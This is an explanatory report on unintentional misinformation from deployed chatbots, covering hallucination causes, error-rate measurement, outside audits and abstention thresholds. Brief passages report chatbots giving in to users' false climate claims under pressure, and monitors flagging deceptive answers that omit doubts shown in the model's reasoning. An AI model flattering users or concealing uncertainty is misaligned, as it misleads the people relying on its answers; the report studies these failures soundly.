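# Defences against unintentional misinformation from deployed AI systems

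## What unintentional AI misinformation is and why defences against deliberate falsehood miss it

Unintentional AI misinformation is a false or misleading statement that an AI system produces without its maker, its user or any third party intending to deceive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and search engines that place AI-written summaries above their links, answer questions for a very large number of people. Some of those answers contain invented quotations, deadlines from the wrong year or jokes presented as facts. Governments, platforms and researchers have spent years building defences against false information, but mostly to stop people or groups who spread it on purpose.

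### Falsehood without a speaker

Disinformation is falsehood spread on purpose. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses "misinformation" for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the motive, which makes disinformation one kind of misinformation. Other writers reserve "misinformation" for honest error. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that neither the facts nor the model's sources support. Some unintentional errors are not hallucinations, such as when a chatbot accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake.

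These definitions were developed for human speakers, and AI errors don't fit them well. Someone who passes on a false rumour usually believes it, while a propagandist may not believe a claim but wants to persuade people of it. Shao argues that a hallucination involves neither belief nor a wish to persuade. The user's question starts the process, but the particular falsehood results from the way the system works.

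A company that runs a chatbot does not intend any particular false answer, but it knows that some answers will be false. Its position is closer to that of a manufacturer with a known defect rate than to that of a liar or someone who unknowingly repeats a false rumour.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, makes the same separation by intent. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and codes them by who or what causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. It lists "false or misleading information" as an accidental risk and puts disinformation in a separate domain, under malicious actors. About half of its entries on false or misleading information are coded as both "unintentional" and "post-deployment".

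Across all subjects, unintended harm that an AI system causes after deployment makes up 14% of the risks that authors have listed, second only to deliberate human misuse after deployment, at 18%. These percentages don't measure how often the harm happens or how bad it is.

### How an answer goes wrong

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, usually with some randomness in the choice. Developers then train the model further so that its answers suit what people ask for. The prediction step doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The likely continuation is usually true when a fact appears often and consistently in the training text, but it is less likely to be true when the fact appears rarely or not at all. As some evidence of this pattern, Shao cites a test on scientific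 topics with a broad consensus, in which only 0.6% of the academic references ChatGPT supplied were invented, far below the rates in earlier studies.

Invented facts are the clearest result. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, put neutrally worded questions to several chatbots about claims its reporters were checking. One question was about a video of a fire in Glasgow that people were sharing as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT attributed the footage to N12, an Israeli news outlet, gave a posting date of October 26, 2024, and said it showed a residential fire on "Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv". Identifications of news footage normally include an outlet, a date and a street, so a model can complete the pattern with plausible entries for each. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the video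 files. That may well explain why the model had so little to go on, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a street name.

Outdated facts have a different origin, since a model's stored knowledge does not update after training. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an editor at *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the event. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT denied that it had happened and attributed the confusion to causes such as "social media misinformation". That version's training data ended in September 2024, so *Wired* described the error as expected behaviour. The Columbia Journalism Review found this explanation insufficient, because if the end of training were the real limit, the answers would be out of date every time, and researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found that they were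 not. ChatGPT can search the web for recent news, but it may not do so for a given question, which is a separate point of failure.

A system that searches can still misread what it finds. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, presented a Manchester City Council notice about a lease as evidence that preparations for a government office, "Number 10 North", had begun before the politician Andy Burnham won a seat in Parliament. Full Fact found that the notice was unrelated. In such systems, the software adds the retrieved text to the model's input, and the model continues from there. If a document shares a city and a rough date with the question, the model is likely to write a sentence connecting the two, whether or not the document supports it.

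Researchers usually distinguish factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model received (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). One can occur without the other. According to an analysis described by Petrova (2026) in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, lacked support in the cited source, though some of those claims may still be true.

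AI systems can also fail in the opposite way, by faithfully repeating a bad source. In Shao's opening example, from February 2025, a Google AI Overview cited an April Fool's article about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. The article's author was joking, Google was not trying to mislead anyone, and the user had only run a search. In a statement published by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, a Google spokesperson said that AI Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". Matching words helps find pages on a subject but does little to separate true pages from false ones, and for an odd enough query the joke may be the best match. Models also repeat falsehoods without searching, because common misconceptions appear often in their training text.

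The last kind of error begins with the user. In a study that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026, researchers got correct answers about climate from fifteen models and then disputed those answers. Under repeated pressure, every model at some point adopted the user's false claim, though Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) notes that this did not happen on every question. The probable cause is later training that encourages sycophancy, meaning answers that please at the expense of accuracy. Slattery and colleagues list such training among the common sources of AI misinformation.

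In all of these cases, a model usually gives an answer even when it is unlikely to be right, partly because the common way of scoring models rewards a guess over "I don't know". The reader then sees a guessed street name stated in the same tone as the capital of France.

### Defences that need a deceiver

Watermarks and provenance records are a standard proposal against disinformation. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator leaves in its text or images. A provenance record is a signed history attached to a file, showing who made the file and with what tools. Both show where content came from. The summary about the bees came from Google, appeared on Google's own page and was labelled as AI in its name, so even a perfect watermark would have given the reader no new information.

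Provenance marks can help when the fact in question is where something came from. In several of the errors in Full Fact's trial, a chatbot said that an AI-generated picture was real, such as one of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight. A readable mark in the picture could have prevented those errors, but not the false lease story or the denial of Maduro's capture.

Removing accounts requires a culprit, and sometimes there is one even when an AI system delivers the falsehood. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women, helped by AI Overviews that had picked up a false story that he was a professional football player. Investigators can charge a suspect, and Google can remove the pages he planted. In the Glasgow case, the falsehood came from ChatGPT without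 anyone planting it, so there was no culprit's account to remove.

A case reported by ProPublica lies between these two. Its reporters found the website of a Texas oil storage company that claimed more than 850 employees and six global hubs. The phone numbers were dead, and the reporters could find no trace of the executives online. The company was legally registered, but everything on the site appeared to be fiction, produced with a cheap AI website builder. Google's AI Overview described the company as real and credited it with an industry award. The reporters never learned who had made the site, or whether it was a fraud, a prank or a test page put online by mistake. The hosting firm suspended the account after they asked about it, which removed one bad source but did not change the process that had turned a single unverified website into a confident summary. That process would have produced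 the same summary whatever the site's author had intended.

AI developers also put much work into making models resist malicious prompts. Their staff and outside testers try to trick a model into writing propaganda or dangerous instructions, and the developers then train it to refuse. This helps against abuse, but Full Fact's reporters wrote questions that a reader might reasonably ask. A model has no reason to refuse someone who wants to know how to register to vote.

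Fact-checking carries over better than the other defences, but only in part. Shao objects that fact-checks, and nudges that remind people to think about accuracy, often assume an intentional communicator. A more practical difficulty is that published fact-checks answer claims many people have seen, while a chatbot writes a new answer for one reader that no outsider may ever see. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its articles, some chatbots cited the corrections and others did not. Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer denied that he was the mayor.

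### From question to reader

Defences that do not depend on there being a deceiver have to act on the AI system's answer, or on the conditions in which the system produces it and people use it.

Suppose a voter in Michigan asks a chatbot for the last day to register. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR, describes a study of seven AI services in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The consultancy Dewey Square Group collected the data in October 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Election rules are hard for a language model to get right. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that they differ between states, counties and precincts and change with every election cycle.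 As a result, many web pages about them are out of date or apply to a different place.

| Point on the way | How the date can go wrong | What can stop or repair the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The operator opens the service to election questions that it handles badly | Limiting the topics, or releasing the service in stages |
| The question arrives | The model answers from old training data | Declining to answer, or searching first |
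| Search | The best-matching page dates from the last election | Better selection of sources |
| Drafting | The page is current, but the model takes the wrong date from it | An automatic check of the draft against the page |
| Display | The voter takes the date as settled | A link to the election office, stated uncertainty, a warning |
| Use | A newsletter editor copies the date | Human review before publication |
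| Afterwards | Other voters receive the same wrong date | Monitoring, correction, notice to the people misled, legal liability |

Shao compares a series of checks to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research. Each slice has holes, and an error reaches the public when the holes line up. If one check stops a share *a* of the errors and a later check stops a share *b* of those that reach it, the share that gets through both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Two checks that would each stop half of the errors on their own together let a quarter through if they fail independently. Often they don't, because the same fault can mislead both. If a search returns last year's election page, for example, it misleads both the model and an automatic check that compares the answer with that page. In the worst case, the second check catches nothing that the first one missed, and half of the errors still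 get through.

### A running example and three tests

Such different measures are easier to compare at a fixed scale. A hypothetical service that gives 1,000,000 answers a day and gets 5% of them wrong would produce 50,000 errors and 950,000 correct answers. The 5% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy. ProPublica cites an analysis in *The New York Times* that found Google's AI Overviews accurate about nine times in ten. At that rate, the service would make about 100,000 errors a day. Google replied that the analysis had "serious holes".

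The obvious way to test a defence is to count how many of the 50,000 errors it stops before they reach a reader or corrects afterwards. A check's detection rate, the share of wrong answers it flags, may be high for one kind of error and very low for another. A simple count would also favour a defence that removed only harmless errors. In the voting study, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, but 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

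The next test of a defence is how much money and effort it takes and how many correct answers it loses. A service that answered nothing would make no errors, so a figure for errors avoided means little on its own. Suppose a service produces a million answers, 5% of them wrong, and a check flags half of the wrong answers and 8% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate). If the service withholds every flagged answer, it stops 25,000 errors and loses 76,000 correct answers, about three for each error. The loss is this large because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many of them. Coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer, falls from 100% to just under 90%, and the error rate among the remaining answers drops from 5% to about 2.8%. That is probably worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for film trivia.

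The remaining test is how strong the evidence is. The individual errors in Full Fact's trial are plain, but what they show can be disputed. The trial recorded 39 major errors in its first five months, but an error rate can't be calculated without the number of answers. Full Fact's staff used the models through the interface for software developers, and Google and OpenAI both replied that most people don't use their products that way. Google added that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date, and that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest itself, after Full Fact had pointed out the errors. The best evidence for a defence would come from testing a current product on ordinary users' questions, with and without the defence, and having people who don't work for the company grade the answers.

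## Measuring how often live products are wrong

The hypothetical service's 5% error rate was an assumption. To find a live product's real rate, somebody has to sample questions, collect the product's answers, grade each one against reliable evidence and calculate the share that are wrong. They then have to repeat this often enough to notice changes. An operator needs this monitoring to find out which errors are common and whether other measures reduce them, although monitoring alone prevents none of the 50,000 daily errors.

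### Choosing the questions and the unit

A measured error rate can depend more on the choice of questions than on the choice of model. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, including gpt-5-thinking, a slower version that works through a problem before answering. In the company's own tests, reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking without web access wrongly answered 40% of the short factual questions in a set called SimpleQA. With web browsing on, and prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, 4.5% of its factual claims were wrong.

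For a live product, the best sample is a random draw from its logs of user requests, which only the operator has. OpenAI removes personal details from conversations before using them in tests, which can distort the results. Tests before the release of GPT-5.5 suggested that it fabricated facts more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details may have caused false positives. A grader could easily mistake an altered name or date for an invented one.

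A grader can count wrong claims or wrong answers, and the two counts differ a good deal. OpenAI published both counts for two versions of GPT-5 and the older models they replaced, o3 and GPT-4o.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
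| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The figures for claims include minor errors. An average gpt-5-thinking answer contained about 7.5 claims, so a hundred answers contained roughly 34 wrong claims, but only about five answers had a major error. Most of the wrong claims were therefore minor, or several fell in the same answer. To estimate how often readers are seriously misled, we need the share of answers with a major error. That share was 4.8%, so the hypothetical service would send out 48,000 seriously wrong answers a day, close to the assumed 50,000.

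Sample size limits how precisely an operator can measure an error rate. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so if the measured rate is 5% on 1,000 answers, the true rate could be from 3.6% to 6.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%, the operator needs about 6,700 graded answers from before the change and as many from after it. At ten minutes per answer, a person would need more than 1,100 hours to grade each set. This is a good reason to use another AI model as the grader, as OpenAI does.

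### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Graders also make mistakes, and when errors are rare, those mistakes can greatly distort the measured error rate. Suppose 5% of a million answers are wrong, and a grader flags 90% of the wrong answers but also 5% of the correct ones. It flags 45,000 wrong answers and 47,500 correct ones. The measured error rate is 9.25%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged answers are correct.

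If *d* is the grader's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, the reported rate *q* is

*q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, which recovers the true 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when their test is imperfect.

The correction depends on accurate values of *d* and *f*. To estimate them, people have to carefully check a sample of answers, including some that the grader passed. The false-alarm rate, *f*, needs the most care. If *f* is really 5%, an operator who believed it was 4% would calculate an error rate of 6.1%, and one who believed it was 6% would calculate 3.9%. Measuring *f* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers that people have checked and found correct.

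Without the correction, improvements look smaller than they are. If the operator halved the true error rate to 2.5%, this grader's figure would fall only from 9.25% to 7.1%. The uncorrected figures still rank two models correctly if the grader's own error rates are the same for both. Those rates may differ if the grader makes some of the same mistakes as one model, for instance because both rely on the same outdated web page.

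For its tests on ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access and had people independently judge the claims it had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. When staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to spot more real errors than the people did.

The 75% agreement rate cannot go into the formula because it does not separate missed errors from false alarms. The checked sample also probably contained more doubtful claims than a random sample would. The grader failed at most 12.9% of any model's claims. On a random sample, people could therefore disagree with it a quarter of the time only if they found many errors that it had passed, but OpenAI saw the opposite.

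The low reported rate limits how many false alarms the grader could have raised. If it had wrongly failed more than 4.5% of correct claims, the reported rate could hardly have been as low as 4.5%. The reported rate does not limit how many errors the grader could have missed. If the grader caught only 60% of the wrong claims and raised no false alarms, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking would be 7.5%.

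### One model with two error rates

In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and repeated the same kind of test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed as well as its predecessors or slightly better. It also puts the model's error rate with browsing on below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current news. The card gives the overall rates in charts, and the December figures below are as Lyubimova reports them.

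| Model | Source | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, the share of wrong claims for GPT-5 Thinking fell by three quarters, while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. A better model would not normally produce both changes, so the test had probably changed. The December card doesn't explain the difference. On its launch page for GPT-5.2, OpenAI says it set reasoning effort to the maximum and switched on a search tool. Longer and more thoroughly researched answers would contain more claims, which would dilute the share of wrong claims and give each answer more chances to include a major error.

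This effect would have to be large, because if wrong claims and major errors had kept their August proportions, the December answers would have needed about 47 claims each, compared with seven or eight in August. A grader that split answers into smaller claims or a different sample of prompts could also have contributed.

The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing the news site Mashable, gives another set of figures for the same model. The average rates are 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, apparently without browsing.

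Between August and December, the like-for-like error rate fell from 1.1% to 0.8%. Comparing August's 4.5% with December's 0.8% overstates the improvement as more than fivefold, because the two figures are not like for like. GPT-5.1, released in between, did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, which is the kind of setback regular monitoring is meant to catch.

### Newer tests on ChatGPT conversations

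OpenAI's 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra instead test factuality on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against reading the resulting error rates as production rates, since they should be much higher than those in normal use. It reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) found Sol only slightly better than GPT-5.5.

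The results for GPT-5.5 again depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but OpenAI found that the share of answers containing an error fell by only 3%, because the new model made more claims per answer.

Flagged conversations help identify errors worth fixing, but they don't reliably show how common errors are, because users flag only what they notice. Few people who don't know Tel Aviv would flag an invented street there. Comparing models on these conversations also puts older models at some disadvantage, because an older model had already made an error in each one.

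Other published figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to measure how often a model makes false statements about its own abilities, so 4.2% is not a general factual error rate. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for everyday use, OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. This is a relative reduction, so it is consistent with a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

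A newer method aims to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes the last answer, has the new model write a replacement and labels the result automatically. To check the method, the company replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the model's behaviour in real use. For misbehaviour such as fabricating facts or concealing uncertainty, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast were 5%, the actual rate would typically be between 3.3% and 7.5%. The card describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but adds that the automatic judge is less precise for this category.

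Replaying conversations works best for measuring common errors. OpenAI says that purpose-built tests better cover rare but severe risks, which would presumably include a wrong drug dose. Outsiders can also use the method, by replaying public conversations. When OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, its forecasts of failure rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in production. That is good enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to distinguish a 4% rate from a 5% rate.

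Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran automatic monitors on conversations from a trial with real users. They classed 1.6% of the model's behaviour as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This category includes fabricated citations and answers more confident than the model's own reasoning. The monitors read that reasoning, so they can detect when the model expresses a doubt there but leaves it out of the answer. They may miss mistakes where the reasoning shows no doubt.

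### Audits by outsiders

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest outside audits. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

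At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Not all of these answers were necessarily false, because the most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, and that could include a true answer with a missing or wrong link. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing. The figure for the other three assistants together was about 34%.

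Even the 20% is hard to generalise, because the prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users don't do, and the graders worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies treat their journalism. Although there were many answers, they all came from the same 30 questions, and the rate of problems varied widely between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, against 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. A different set of 30 questions could have produced quite a different total.

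The differences between questions may be more useful to an operator than the overall result. Assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and disputed judgements, so an operator could handle those subjects differently. A companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU team lists the types of error in detail, including an over-confident tone, so other auditors could grade answers the same way.

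OpenAI's figure of under 1% for current news and the broadcasters' 20% measure different things. OpenAI counted individual claims by a newer reasoning model, graded by an AI, while the broadcasters counted whole answers from free products, graded by journalists.

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests how often chatbots repeat false claims. Its analysts choose ten false claims in circulation and send each chatbot three prompts about each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request a propagandist might make. In August 2025, the ten chatbots tested repeated the false claim in 35% of cases, up from 18% a year earlier.

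The neutral questions come closest to testing for unintentional misinformation. Leading questions are also relevant, since some users sincerely believe the rumour they ask about, but the propagandist's request is a case of misuse. The 35% figure combines all three types of prompt. If chatbots fail least often on neutral questions, as seems likely, their failure rate on those is below 35%, but the combined figure doesn't show by how much. Each chatbot also gets only ten neutral questions, so a single answer changes its score on them by ten percentage points.

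Part of the increase NewsGuard measured came from chatbots answering more often. In August 2024 they gave no answer to 31% of the prompts, and a year later they answered all of them. Among the prompts they did answer, the share repeating the falsehood rose from 26% to 35%, a rise about half as large as the one in the headline figure. The share of all prompts on which they correctly rejected the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Assistants in the BBC/EBU audit also rarely refused, declining 17 of 3,113 questions.

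### Errors compared with what?

An error rate shows how often a product is wrong, but not whether its users would have been better informed without it. If the hypothetical service replaced web searches that would have left people with a wrong answer 4% of the time, the net increase would be 10,000 wrong answers a day, not 50,000. OpenAI mostly compares its models with its older ones, which shows progress but not whether the product is more accurate than the alternatives. The broadcasters graded only the assistants, so their study doesn't show how news sites or search results would have scored on the same criteria.

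In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the United Kingdom and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. They then ran randomised trials in which 2,858 participants researched political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell about as much with the chatbot as with internet search.

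This is stronger evidence about harm than any error count, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a method and measured what they believed afterwards. It weakens the claim that replacing search with chatbots must leave voters worse informed. But the researchers measured average knowledge of political issues, and a chatbot could match search on that measure and still give the residents of one district the wrong registration deadline.

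### Whether publishing error rates leads to improvement

The best case for publishing audit results comes from the BBC, which ran a similar audit before the international BBC/EBU study. In the BBC's part of that study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in the earlier audit. If the 37% is based on about 120 answers (30 questions put to four assistants), its margin of error is nearly nine points either way. The fall is probably real, although the product versions changed between the audits.

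Publication may not have caused the improvement. The companies were replacing their models throughout this period for commercial reasons, and OpenAI's tests showed large gains between o3 and GPT-5 on prompts unrelated to the BBC. NewsGuard had also been publishing its results, but the rate of repeated falsehoods in its tests rose. Full Fact's retests after publication, described in the previous section, had mixed results.

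An auditor could easily run a fairer test by finding a few hundred errors, publishing a random half, keeping the rest secret and asking the products all the questions again some months later. If the published errors disappeared faster, publicity would have helped correct those particular answers. If both halves improved equally, the cause would more likely be general progress, or a broad effort to improve accuracy that the publicity may or may not have prompted. The EBU (2025) says it is looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, which would provide the repeated rounds this test needs.

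## Training and instructing a system to decline when it is unsure

A system that says "I don't know" instead of guessing wrong prevents an error before anyone reads it. Researchers call this abstention, and the BBC/EBU audit found that chatbots seldom do it. Abstention only helps if the system declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. If the hypothetical service, which gets 5% of its answers wrong, declined questions at random, it would lose nineteen correct answers for every error it prevented.

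### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student in an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, the student should never leave a blank. Even a guess with a 2% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.02. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, so they tend to choose versions that guess.

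Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI graders to mark replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer can score higher than an honest refusal.

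The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows the effect on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The researchers gave two OpenAI models the questions alone, then again with a note that only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
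| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it got an additional 5.8% of the questions right and an additional 55.9% wrong. By declining, it had given up about one correct answer for every ten errors it avoided. The bare questions did not mention declining, so GPT-5-mini presumably learned to decline in training.

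This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. To find out, a developer could train the same model twice, choosing between versions by accuracy in one run and by a score that penalises errors in the other.

### Why some errors survive training

Kalai and colleagues trace the guesses to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model can produce falsehoods after this stage even if every sentence it learned from was true.

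The proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into true and false. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can use it as a sorter by counting a statement as true if its probability is above a certain cutoff. The test set for the sorter is half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones. If the sorter does badly, the model must be giving a good deal of probability to false statements, and it will sometimes write them. The result is

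(error rate in writing) ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The ratio between them is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right: a person has one birthday and 364 other dates that could pass for it. The last term, *δ*, is a measure of poor calibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cutoff with their actual share of the text. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

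A model can learn to sort correct spellings from wrong ones because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot pick out the true date of a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow none.

For facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items in a sample have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Local election rules probably appear rarely, as many birthdays do, so models are more likely to get them wrong.

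This account does not explain why models have often made up references to books and articles, since real ones usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

The proof also applies only to models that have had no training after pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and said "I don't know" to every other question would never hallucinate, and later training can move a model partway towards that behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that better models will still need to decline sometimes, because some questions have no available answer.

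### The threshold rule

If the scoring encourages guessing, one remedy is to change it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns *t*, a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*, so the system should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*, the confidence threshold.

A penalty for errors has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and an error costs *L*, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. That is above zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*), so a threshold of *t* corresponds to a penalty of

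*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold *t* of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.75 means a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. At *t* = 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right should decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. With an 80% chance, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

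The rule also limits how many correct answers the operator loses when the system declines. If the system's probabilities are accurate, every question it declines at *t* = 0.75 had at most a 75% chance of a correct answer, so the operator loses, on average, at most three correct answers for each error it prevents.

Choosing the threshold *t* means judging how bad an error would be. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't quantify the differences. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the threshold in the prompt, so that one model can guess in a quiz and abstain elsewhere. Users rarely state a threshold, but an operator could put one in the hidden instructions that accompany each question.

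### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. Declining every question would score zero. All four models scored above zero at a threshold of 0.5 but below zero at 0.75 and 0.9, because they had not become nearly cautious enough for the stated penalty.

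A model that declines more often isn't necessarily following the threshold in its prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, taken from three stages of training in four model families. With a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, they declined to answer 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

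The wording of the instruction affected abstention much more than the threshold value did. At the same threshold of 0.75, asking for a brief reply reduced abstention to 9%. Permission to abstain, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention.

A model that already declines 91% of questions has little room to decline more, but Moon found that the higher threshold also added at most 3.4 points in four other models, which declined between 38% and 66%. Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A system following the rule would never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one, but without the "I abstain" line the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%.

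The models may have been unable to judge their own chances of being correct, so Moon showed them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models seem to have relied partly on their own assessment instead of the stated probability, so the test does not fully isolate the cause. The main models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the much larger ones in the *Nature* study did respond to the threshold.

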